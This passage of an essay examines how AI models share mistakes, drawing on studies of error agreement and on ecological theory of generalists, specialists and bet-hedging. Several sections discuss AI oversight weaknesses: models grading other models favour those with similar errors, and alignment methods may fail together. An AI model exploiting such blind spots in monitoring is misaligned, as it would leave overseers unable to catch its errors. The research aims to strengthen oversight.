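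More accurate models agreed with each other more. On HELM, the expected agreement between two models from different companies was about 60 per cent if both had average accuracy, and about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (7) or a shared architecture (8).

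Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. An earlier measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

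error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If our two models agreed on 91 per cent of questions, they would score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities each model gives to all the options. Mistakes still become more similar under their measure as models become more capable.

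Part of the trend could be harmless. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and two strong models may agree because both have ruled out the implausible options and chosen the one plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure distinguishes a nearly right answer from a bad mistake. But agreement on a plausible wrong answer is the worst case for anyone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors, because nothing looks wrong.

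This affects setups in which one model monitors another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. The correlation weakened after controlling for the graded models' actual accuracy, but remained between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a bigger Llama model as 67 per cent correct, though on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51 per cent.

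Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms hiring for the same job each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model rated highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because every firm would pick the same people. Using different models therefore spread interviews among more applicants, but much less than independent choices would have. Some applicants may be unsuitable for the job, in which case it is right that no firm interviews them.

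In a related simulation, firms collectively hired the best people when each used one of the newest models. These models were more alike than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A developer choosing between one good policy and several worse ones faces the same tradeoff.

### A correlation that is easy to misread

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro excluded the questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and concludes that the three models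 are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

The measure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing could separately draw random probabilities centred on 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the questions turned out yes, the correlation between their errors would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, although their forecasts were unrelated. The models' forecasts were better than random, so this example doesn't show that they were unrelated, but a figure of 0.77 is little evidence of shared reasoning on its own. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from errors defined the same way.

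All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the errors of a typical pair from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure needs similar care because each error is the model's rating minus a human one, so any quirk in the human's rating affects every model's error.

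### What names and numbers of models reveal

A developer who wants variety will probably start by buying from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regressions, this helps a little on average, but models from different companies can still fail in very similar ways. On HELM, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A customer who bought both to check one against the other would have got something very close to a single model.

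Separately branded models can become alike through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied how this affects weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They estimated how many distinct hostile inputs an attacker would need to defeat a given share of a group of models. Among small networks that read handwritten digits, a group with varied architectures and training needed more such inputs than a group whose members differed only in their random starting points. They then trained 20 of the varied networks on labels from a common teacher. Fewer inputs were then enough to defeat most of the group, but each network was about as hard to defeat on its own as before, so testing the networks one at a time would have missed the change.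 Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude Opus also had lower estimated group robustness than the models they came from.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure of similarity between models that was more informative than brand. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including a version of GPT-5.6, and compressed them with a file-compression program. Texts that share patterns of wording and structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled copies of each answer to account for similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often. They then measured how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate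 benchmarks.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike also shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most alike pairs to 0.086 among the least alike. The excess was almost the same whether a pair's answers were similar or different in meaning, so similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether two models fail on the same inputs.

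Pairs of models that write more differently tend to fail together less often, but the effect is weak. With capability and meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between writing differently and failing together averaged −0.22 (95 per cent interval −0.31 to −0.12), which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in rank. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but Tieman and Markou could rule out zero on only four. Differences in writing could help a developer shortlist pairs, but the developer would still need to measure joint failures on the task itself, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

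The number of models is no better a guide than their names. Suppose the errors of *n* models all have the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error, as a fraction of a single model's, is

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

With ρ at 0.5, ten models give 0.55. Adding more models can never bring it below 0.5, which two independent models would achieve.

### Too much agreement, compared with what?

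Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one regards as normal. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion entirely. Kim and colleagues, who included Garg, compared agreement with what random choice among the wrong answers would produce. Goel and colleagues allowed for each model's overall accuracy. Neither study allowed for some questions being harder than others.

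Jo and colleagues added difficulty by means of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* is right on question *i* is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where *b*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as an item of its own, so that a tempting wrong answer could count as hard. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards in this way, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative.

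The disagreement is easier to see in the example where a tenth of the inputs are hard. Each program failed on 10 per cent of the hard inputs, and both failed on 1 per cent of them, as independence predicts. Someone who allows for difficulty will therefore find no excess agreement, while someone who ignores it will find ten times as many joint failures as they would expect if failures were independent. Both would find that the programs fail together on one in a thousand of all inputs.

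The raw rate of joint failure seems to me the right number for deciding how to deploy models, because a catastrophe does the same harm whatever its cause. The baseline matters more when a developer wants to know how to reduce joint failures. Replacing one of two models that fail together might help if they fail because they learned from the same data, but it won't help if the case is hard for any system that could do the job.

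An estimate of how hard an input is, if based on AI models' results, may apply only to AI models. The Stanford researchers compared three systems with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The three systems failed or succeeded together more often than the baseline predicted on darker skin, and slightly less often on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. Calling the pictures of darker skin "hard" would be misleading, because the difficulty seems specific to the systems.

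Jo and colleagues ran into this problem in a second experiment. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the method counted any question that all of them got wrong as a hard question. As they added models from other developers, the excess among OpenAI's models reappeared. Similarity between models is therefore hardest to detect when the sample contains no other models to compare them with. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models on HELM are fairly independent or so similar that the method misses it.

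A purely statistical test cannot show whether models fail independently. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint successes and failures is compatible with independence if the analysis includes enough hidden features of the questions. In the extreme case, a question's hidden feature is the complete list of which models get it right, and no correlation remains once that list is known. Analysts have to decide on other grounds which features are reasonable to include.

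### Training models to fail separately

A developer could try to train models that fail on different inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that are seldom all wrong about the same case. The simplest method is to divide the data. If a model trained on *n* examples gets a certain case wrong with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate sets of *n* examples all get it wrong with probability *q*ᵏ. If *q* is 20 per cent, three models are all wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, but the developer needs three times as much data as for one model.

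Training three times on the same data is cheaper, but whether it works depends on where the mistakes come from. If the data happen to misrepresent a case, every model will make the same mistake, but if the mistake comes from random choices made during training, a run with different random choices may well get the case right.

The paper's main positive result is about replicable learning methods, which nearly always produce the same model from different samples of data when their random choices are held fixed. These methods can still produce different models if the developer makes new random choices for each run, because the sample hardly affects the outcome and most of the variation must therefore come from those choices. The chance that all the models are wrong about a case then shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, at a rate that depends on *q* and on how replicable the method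 is.

If a group is missing from the training data, every model may make the same mistake about the whole group, and in the worst case no training method can prevent this. When a group makes up one in a thousand of the population and the dataset contains a thousand people, the chance that the group is missing is 37 per cent. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand takes about seven thousand people. In general, the amount of extra data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the chance of joint failure that the developer will accept. Similarly, if a type of saw is missing from the training data, every machinery assistant trained on it could make the same mistake about that saw.

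These results are about yes-or-no classification, and the proof of the limit assumes that some available rule would classify everything correctly. The guarantees are also useful only for cases that a single run would probably get right. The results do not establish that language model training methods are replicable, so for now they help a developer understand where variety could come from more than how to get it from a large model.

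### Alignment methods that fail together

The experiments on language models measured mistakes, and a model can answer questions badly without having bad aims. Nardo's models of mixed deployment depend on how often different AI models would be misaligned together, and a low rate of shared wrong answers on a benchmark would not show that shared misalignment is rare.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come closer to the question by comparing the methods that developers use to align models. They consider seven techniques, including training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having two models debate in front of a human judge. They ask which of seven general conditions could make each technique fail. These conditions include developers being unwilling to accept the loss of performance that safety requires, and a sudden or extreme jump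 in what AI systems can do. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes but differ enough that some are worth pursuing for their variety.

Their analysis rests on argument because nobody can yet observe how these techniques perform on the very capable systems they are meant for. They identify conditions in which the techniques could fail together but do not estimate how likely those conditions are. If ten techniques each failed independently 10 per cent of the time, and any one of them working was enough for safety, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats every technique, the total risk would be at least 1 per cent, however many techniques the developer added.

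Dung and Mai therefore suggest that research should often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of existing methods. Suppose a developer has a technique that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 per cent of the time, and only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2 per cent chance.

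## Generalists, specialists and policies that adapt to their surroundings

The simplest machinery assistants are extreme specialists. An assistant that always stops the machine makes the right choice in every workshop but the wrong one in every hospital. A developer can often train a generalist instead, which handles most alarms acceptably at both kinds of site but is not the best at either. Another option is often a conditional policy that recognises where it is. Biologists have compared the same options for decades, often using a method that the ecologist Richard Levins introduced in the 1960s.

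### Levins's fitness sets

Levins plotted each possible type of organism as a point on a graph, with its success in one environment on one axis and its success in a second environment on the other. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) calls the set of these points the fitness set. Only its outer edge, or frontier, matters here, because for any type inside the edge, another does better in both environments.

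Suppose we measure a policy's success by the share of alarms it handles safely. A workshop specialist scores 1.0 in workshops and 0.5 in hospitals, and a hospital specialist scores the reverse. Equal numbers of the two, placed at random, average 0.75 in both environments, which is the midpoint of the straight line between the specialists' scores. A generalist that scores 0.9 in both does better than this mixture, and the frontier curves outward beyond the line. If the best available generalist scores only 0.7 in both, the frontier curves inward and the mixture does better.

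(Levins calls a fitness set with an outward-curving frontier convex, but Ravigné, Dieckmann and Olivieri (2009), in *Live Where You Thrive*, point out that other biologists call the same curve concave. Neither usage has anything to do with whether harm is convex.)

The frontier curves outward when the two environments differ by less than the range of conditions that one type can tolerate, and inward when they differ by more. *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes* (Wang and Dai, 2019) simulates pairs of environments with varying similarity. Each organism had 12 genetic sites, and each site's effect on success was either the same in both environments or reversed. When each site interacted with three others, generalists were fitter on average than specialists only if about 9 of the 12 effects were the same. When every site interacted with all the others, about 7 were enough.

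### Meeting one environment or many

Levins also distinguished environments by their grain. In a fine-grained environment, an individual meets both kinds of conditions many times, while in a coarse-grained one it spends its whole life in a single kind. *A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson, 2024) notes that the same landscape can be fine-grained for one species and coarse-grained for another. A machinery assistant installed at one site has a coarse-grained environment, while a chat assistant that answers a carpenter one minute and a hospital technician the next has a fine-grained one.

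When the grain is fine, an individual's overall success is an average of its success in the two environments,

*W* = *pW*₁ + (1 − *p*)*W*₂,

where *p* is the share of its time in environment 1. With workshops making up 60 per cent of the total, the workshop specialist scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The better generalist beats this with 0.9, but the worse one loses to it with 0.7. Levins concluded that an outward-curving frontier leads to a single generalist, and an inward-curving one to a single specialist in the more common environment.

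The calculation changes if the environment shifts for the whole population from one generation to the next. Successes then multiply, because the survivors of one generation are the parents of the next, and the quantity to compare is

*W*₁^*p* × *W*₂^(1 − *p*).

Levins applied this product rule to coarse-grained environments too. The table compares the two rules, with *p* at 0.6.

| Population | Average rule | Product rule |
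|---|---|---|
| Generalists that score 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Generalists that score 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Workshop specialists only | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| 80% workshop and 20% hospital specialists | 0.780 | 0.765 |

The better generalist scores highest under both rules. Without it, workshop specialists alone score highest under the average rule, but the mixture scores highest under the product rule because a low score in either environment lowers the product.

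Levins checked these conclusions with models that made different assumptions, and described the truth he sought as "the intersection of independent lies". In one model, a population has a fixed total of success to divide among environments, and the share it gives to one does nothing for it in any other. Under the average rule it should put everything into the most common environment, but under the product rule it should divide the total in proportion to how often each environment occurs, which here means 60 to 40.

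For a developer with a thousand fixed sites, a mixture of policies placed at random cannot beat the best single policy, even though the environment is coarse-grained. The harms from alarms mishandled at different sites in the same year add up rather than multiply, so the average rule gives the expected harm. The product rule matters to a developer when every instance faces the same change at once and losses compound, which is the usual setting for bet-hedging.

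Levins's method also assumes that a type's success doesn't depend on which other types are present. *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2004) extends the method to cases where it does. A developer would need a similar extension if its policies helped or hindered one another.

A policy can also fall between a full generalist and a specialist in one environment. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* describes a model with three environments, in which a single generalist type split into three types as one parameter fell below a critical value. Each of these types grew well in two environments and poorly in the third. Specialists in just one environment did not coexist stably at any parameter setting studied. A developer with many kinds of site could likewise train policies that each cover several kinds.

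### Training on varied environments

Robotics developers often deliberately vary the training environment. In domain randomisation, a simulator changes conditions such as friction, lighting or sensor delay from one practice run to the next, so the policy cannot depend on any single setting. Training then raises the policy's average success over the simulated conditions. This is Levins's average rule, except that the developer chooses *p*.

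If the frontier curves outward, such training should produce a generalist. If it curves inward and the policy cannot tell the conditions apart, the policy with the best average score is a specialist in the condition the simulator produces most often. A developer who simulated hospitals 60 per cent of the time would get a hospital specialist. At the thousand real sites, of which only 40 per cent are hospitals, it would score 0.7, while a workshop specialist would have scored 0.8. Randomised training doesn't guarantee a policy that works everywhere, and the mix of simulated conditions can determine where it fails.

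The order in which a population encounters its environments can also matter. In Wang and Dai's model, a population improves through one mutation at a time until no single mutation helps. In a constant environment, it then stops evolving. If the environment switches, a specialist can usually improve again, but a generalist is already at a peak in both environments and stays there. Populations therefore reached the fittest generalists from more starting points when two environments alternated than when the environment stayed constant.

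The effect was largest when the environments were moderately similar. Very different environments shared few or no peaks, and switching between nearly identical ones did little to move specialists off their peaks. It is uncertain how far this result applies to neural networks, because developers usually train them by slightly adjusting a great many weights at each step.

### Sending specialists to the right place

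A developer who knows something about each site does not have to place specialists at random. If a share *a* of the sites gets the right specialist, the average score is

1.0 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*) = 0.5 + 0.5*a*.

This is higher than the better generalist's 0.9 only if *a* is above 80 per cent. Guessing "workshop" every time is right for 60 per cent of the sites and scores 0.8. Using customer records that identify 95 per cent of the sites correctly would score 0.975.

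In general, if a specialist scores *h* at home and *b* away, and the generalist scores *g* in both environments, specialists win when

*a* > (*g* − *b*)/(*h* − *b*).

Improving the generalist's score from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent, as does lowering the specialists' score away from home from 0.5 to 0. The threshold is more sensitive to small changes in the specialists' home score than in their away score. Lowering the home score from 1.0 to 0.95 raises the threshold from 80 to about 89 per cent, while lowering the away score from 0.5 to 0.45 raises it only to about 82 per cent.

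Some AI systems make this allocation separately for each request. A program called a router passes the request to one of several specialised models, and the same 80 per cent threshold applies to the router's accuracy. The developer can also keep the generalist for requests where the router's confidence is low. Suppose the router is 99 per cent accurate on half the requests and 60 per cent accurate on the other half, and its confidence shows which half a request belongs to. Using specialists for every request gives 0.8975, slightly worse than the generalist alone. Using specialists for the first half and the generalist for the second gives 0.9475.

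In nature, the ability to choose a habitat strongly favours specialists. Ravigné and colleagues modelled organisms with two inherited traits, one for how well they are adapted to each of two habitats and the other for how likely they are to settle in each. They illustrate the first trait with the functions

*w*₁ = 1 − *sx*^γ and *w*₂ = 1 − *s*(1 − *x*)^γ,

where *x* runs from 0 for a specialist in habitat 1 to 1 for a specialist in habitat 2, *s* is the greatest loss from being in the wrong habitat, and γ sets the shape of the frontier. Setting *s* to 0.5 and γ to about 2.3 reproduces the assistants' scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A γ above 1 gives an outward-curving frontier, which favours generalists as long as habitat choice is fixed.

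When habitat choice could also evolve, the models produced specialists whatever the shape of the frontier, unless genetic constraints prevented it. A slight preference for one habitat makes adaptation to it more useful, and better adaptation in turn makes the preference more useful. In the assistant example, a specialist at 1.0 outperforms the generalist at 0.9 once specialists can reliably reach the right site.

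Whether one specialist or two evolved depended on the life cycle and on whether competition limited population size within each habitat or across both. A lineage can do well by abandoning the second habitat, but a developer with customers in hospitals still has to serve them, so it needs both specialists and has to pay to train and maintain both.

Generalists keep their advantage when individuals often end up in the wrong place. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) describes disease models in which more transmission between types of host favours generalist parasites, even when being a generalist has drawbacks. An assistant on a portable machine that staff carry between buildings is in a similar position, because even if it starts in the right building, it may well be in a different one a month later.

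### What being a generalist costs

So far, the generalist has traded performance for breadth, scoring lower in each environment than the specialist for that environment. Levins asked why, if environments vary everywhere, not every species is a flexible generalist. The usual answer is this kind of trade-off. But Visher and Boots report that researchers who tried to measure trade-offs often failed to find them. Among viruses, success in one host has correlated negatively, positively or not at all with success in another.

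One reason may be that many organisms are well inside the frontier. In experiments on yeast, specialists performed best at each metabolic task and no genotype crossed the frontier, but many fell short of it. An organism inside the frontier can improve at every task at once, so the trade-off appears only when it gets close to the frontier. Visher and Boots cite another experiment in which generalists at first adapted to several resources as quickly as specialists did, but later fell behind.

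The same reasoning applies to AI models. Early in training, a model may get better at workshop and hospital alarms together as it learns to read sensors, so early results could suggest that a generalist loses no performance on either task. Later, training for one task may change weights that the other relies on, which machine-learning researchers call interference. A larger network may have room for both skills, allowing better combined performance on the two tasks. A developer should therefore compare generalists and specialists that have had as much training as the model it intends to deploy.

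Generalists can also do worse than specialists even when their skills don't directly conflict. If an organism lives in only one environment per generation, selection acts only on the genes that matter there. In a generalist lineage, selection therefore maintains each set of genes less strongly, and the lineage's abilities can decay. A larger population can partly offset this by producing more useful mutations, though these still take longer to spread.

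Bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment may have lost abilities through both trade-offs and disuse. After 20,000 generations on a new food source, they had lost some ability to use other foods soon after gaining the ability to use the new one, which suggested a direct trade-off. A reanalysis at 50,000 generations found larger losses in lineages with high mutation rates, as expected if unused abilities were also decaying.

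AI developers face a comparable constraint in the amount of training data they have. If 1,000 training examples cover two environments equally, a generalist gets 500 from each. Two specialists trained on 500 examples each get no more data about their own environments, and neither can learn from the other's examples what the environments have in common. Unlike a gene, a deployed model's skill does not decay through lack of use while its weights stay fixed, but it can decay if the developer keeps training the model without examples from the old environment.

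### Policies that follow a cue

A conditional policy can in principle perform as well as each specialist does in that specialist's environment. Biologists call the equivalent in organisms phenotypic plasticity. Miller and Draghi (2023), in *Range expansion can promote the evolution of plastic generalism in coarse-grained landscapes*, distinguish plasticity from two other ways of using several environments: producing varied offspring and producing one fixed compromise.

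Miller and Draghi simulated organisms whose trait *z* depended on an environmental cue *c*, apart from some random noise:

*z* = *ac* + *b*.

*a* is how strongly the organism responds to the cue, and *b* is the part of the trait that doesn't depend on the cue. The cue and the ideal trait were both 1,000 in the familiar environment and both 2,000 in a new one. The first organisms had *a* = 0 and *b* = 1,000, so their trait was ideal in the familiar environment and 1,000 too low in the new one. An organism with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would have the ideal trait in both.

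Getting from one to the other is difficult because changing only *a* to 1 gives traits of 2,000 and 3,000, which are wrong in both environments. Plasticity carried no penalty in the model, so the obstacle was this need for coordinated changes. In settled populations, plasticity evolved most often where the two environments were finely intermixed, as the classical theory predicts.

In populations spreading into empty land, plasticity evolved most often where each environment occupied large blocks. Specialists could not spread into a block of unfamiliar land, so any mutant that could live there, even poorly, had free space to fill. Lineages typically changed specialism several times before becoming plastic. A flexible policy is therefore not always easiest to acquire in the environments where it is most useful.

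Plasticity can become almost perfect when environments vary enough and adjusting is easy. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* describes simulated individuals that met ten environmental states in a lifetime and could change their trait instantly and without a fitness penalty. In fewer than 3,000 generations, their traits matched the best value in every state. Software is closer to this ideal than most animals are, because an assistant that learns it is in a hospital can change its behavior without having to rebuild a body.

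*Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity* discusses an argument by Auld and colleagues that most costs of plasticity reduce to two. One is the mismatch when a cue is unreliable or the response takes too long, and the other is the cost of producing and maintaining the ability to respond. For an AI developer, the second includes training the policy in every environment it has to recognise and running whatever mechanism recognises them.

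A cue's reliability depends on timing. Scheiner (2013), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity*, distinguishes the environment in which an organism develops its form from the one in which selection acts on that form. Some water fleas grow longer heads and tails when predators are present, and because they live for only weeks, the predators are probably still there when the new shape is needed. A dragonfly's adult size depends on the food in its pond when it was a larva, which may be a poor guide to the temperatures it will meet as an adult.

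The arithmetic is the same as for placing specialists. If *r* is the probability that the environment at the time of action matches the one the cue indicated, a conditional policy with a specialist's skills scores 0.5 + 0.5*r*, and again needs *r* above 80 per cent to beat the generalist. When the two environments are equally common, *r* equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later environments, so ρ has to be above 0.6. With a strongly negative correlation, the best policy would be to prepare for the opposite of what the cue indicates. Scheiner found that negative correlations can produce responses that look maladaptive.

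An assistant that records "workshop" at installation and never checks again has the same problem as the dragonfly. An assistant that looks at the machine during every alarm has a much more recent cue, but it still has to interpret that cue correctly.

### When the cue stops working

Snowshoe hares turn white for winter and brown for summer, mainly in response to day length. Day length reliably indicates the date, but the date predicts snow less well as winters become shorter. A white hare is easy to see on bare ground, and earlier studies, reviewed in *Snow-mediated plasticity does not prevent camouflage mismatch* (Kumar, Zimova and colleagues, 2020), found that hares whose coats did not match the background had 7 to 12 per cent lower weekly survival. At those rates, five weeks of mismatch would lower survival by 30 to 47 per cent.

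Kumar and colleagues tracked hares in Montana to find out whether they could adjust their coat color to changes in snow cover. They counted a hare as mismatched if the white share of its coat differed from the snow cover around it by at least 60 percentage points. At one site the snow melted early in 2013, and hares there began turning brown 20 days earlier than in 2014. This adjustment was too small to prevent mismatch, and white hares were on snowless ground in 13 of 56 observations in 2013, compared with 1 of 57 in 2014.

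The hares also did not make up for their mismatch through behaviour. Mismatched hares did not choose thicker cover than other hares, and white ones tended to rest on bare ground even though it exposed them.

The harm from a poor cue can depend on the season. *Does coat colour influence survival?* reports that hares in the Yukon between 1977 and 2020 survived the winter better if their coats were whiter in autumn, but that their coat colour in spring had no effect on survival the following summer.

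A cue works because it is statistically related to the environment, and Hasnes-Beninson quotes Levins as saying that the two need not be physically connected. While day length and snow went together, a hare that followed either would have had the right coat, so selection had little opportunity to favour one cue over the other. The relation between day length and snow then changed for every hare in the region at once. Copies of a conditional policy that all follow one cue can likewise fail together when its relation to the environment changes.

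Adaptive policies can also fail in conditions outside the usual range. *Beyond Resistance*, which discusses how bacteria respond to antibiotics and other stresses, explains that flexible responses usually develop under moderate, fairly predictable conditions and can fail under extreme stress. Similarly, an assistant trained on workshops and hospitals may have no suitable response in a chemical plant, where stopping a pump and leaving it running could both be dangerous. Forcing it to classify the plant as a workshop or a hospital would hide this problem.

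### Equally good scores, different policies

The hares' problem has a close counterpart in machine learning, which D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification in 2020 (summarised in the Alignment Newsletter). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently after deployment. The developer can't tell from the score which of these models they have. Which one training produces can depend on details as minor as the random numbers used to set the network's starting weights.

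Suppose every hospital in the developer's data has a backup generator and no workshop does. Policy A has learned to recognise the machine, while policy B has learned to check for a generator. Both score 100 per cent in testing. After deployment, 50 of the 600 workshops have backup generators. Policy A still stops the damaged saws there, but policy B treats those workshops as hospitals and leaves the saws running.

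To tell the two policies apart, the developer needs test sites where the machine and the generator point to different answers. Adding any number of test cases of the same kind would not help. If the developer could test at randomly chosen sites from the real thousand, where 5 per cent break the pattern, a sample of 20 would miss all of those exceptions about 36 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5 per cent of the time. In practice the test data usually exist before the new sites do, so the developer has to guess which features that now occur together might not do so at the new sites, and build test cases that separate them.

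Underspecification also affects the choice between one policy and two. If the developer has both A and B and no test that separates them, installing one everywhere results in either no dangerous workshops or 50, with equal probability. Installing each at a randomly chosen half of the sites results in about 25. The expected number is 25 either way, so the choice depends on whether 50 dangerous workshops would do more than twice the harm of 25. The mixture has another advantage if the developer can run both policies on the same alarms, because they will disagree at exactly the 50 workshops the tests did not cover.

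## Hedging against risks that strike every copy at once

A developer who cannot tell whether policy A or policy B is better loses nothing on average by installing each at half the sites. Hedging in nature usually does involve a loss. Many annual plants, for example, drop some seeds that stay dormant in the soil even when the next season is good for growing. According to *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, theorists in the 1960s explained this as protection against bad years, which could otherwise wipe out all of a plant's offspring at once. The best-known theory is a model the ecologist Dan Cohen published in 1966.

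A simple version shows how the hedge works. Suppose each seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, half of all years are dry, and a dormant seed always survives. If a share *g* of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds multiplies by

4*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 + 3*g* in a wet year, and by 1 − *g* in a dry year.

If every seed germinates, this factor has its highest possible average, 2, but it is zero in a dry year, which ends the family line. If a third of the seeds germinate, the factor is 2 in a wet year and 2/3 in a dry one. The average is only 1.33, but the line grows by a third over each pair of one wet and one dry year, and no other share of germinating seeds gives faster growth.

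### Why growth follows the geometric mean

Levins's product rule applies to the seeds, whose numbers multiply from year to year. If *w*(*t*) is the factor by which a lineage grows in generation *t*, its size after *T* generations is

*N*(*T*) = *N*(0) × *w*(1) × *w*(2) × … × *w*(*T*).

The geometric mean of these factors, the *T*th root of their product, is the constant factor that would give the same final size. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the lineage with the highest average ln *w* ends up the largest. If the generations are independent, that average approaches its expected value over many generations.

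*Adaptive noise* (Viney and Reece, 2013) compares two individuals over four breeding seasons. A has 10, 30, 50 and 30 offspring, and B has 15, 29, 42 and 29. A has the higher arithmetic mean (30 against 28.75), but B has the higher geometric mean (26.98 against 25.90). If these offspring counts were the growth factors of two lineages over four generations, A's lineage would grow from one individual to 450,000 and B's to about 530,000.

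A useful approximation for modest fluctuations is

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ),

where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² the variance. A lineage can therefore gain by lowering its variance even if its average falls a little. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, call a strategy bet-hedging only if it makes this exchange, raising the geometric mean and lowering the arithmetic one. A strategy that raised both would simply be better.

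In a 1987 essay, Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann set out two main ways to hedge. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows a low-risk strategy, like the generalist assistant that copes moderately well with both workshops and hospitals. In diversifying bet-hedging, individuals of the same lineage differ, so that no single kind of year is bad for all of them. Dormant seeds are an example.

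The geometric mean measures success only in some settings. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, describe the simplest setting in which it arises: a large population of asexual organisms with separate generations, whose growth is not limited by crowding. In smaller populations, luck also matters. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that the variance of the logarithmic growth rate also affects the chance of survival, so the type with the higher geometric mean is not always more likely to last.

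### Is the variation really a hedge?

Researchers in Arizona have spent decades tracking desert annuals, plants that sprout, seed and die within a year. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* reports that, over 21 years of records, species whose reproduction varied more with rainfall germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds. Cohen's theory predicts this pattern, because a plant with more variable prospects has more to gain from keeping seeds in reserve.

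The causation could also run the other way. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* points out that a species with a large reserve of seeds can survive with traits that do very well in some years and very badly in others, so the reserve could come before the wide swings.

A test in California had less encouraging results for the theory. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, studied 20 populations of the wildflower *Clarkia xantiana*, using 15 years of population records and three years of field experiments on germination. Delayed germination raised long-term growth in only 7 of the 20. The best germination fraction in the model was also two to five times the observed fraction, so the plants kept far more seeds dormant than hedging required.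 Crowding, which the model left out, and other benefits of delay might explain some of the difference.

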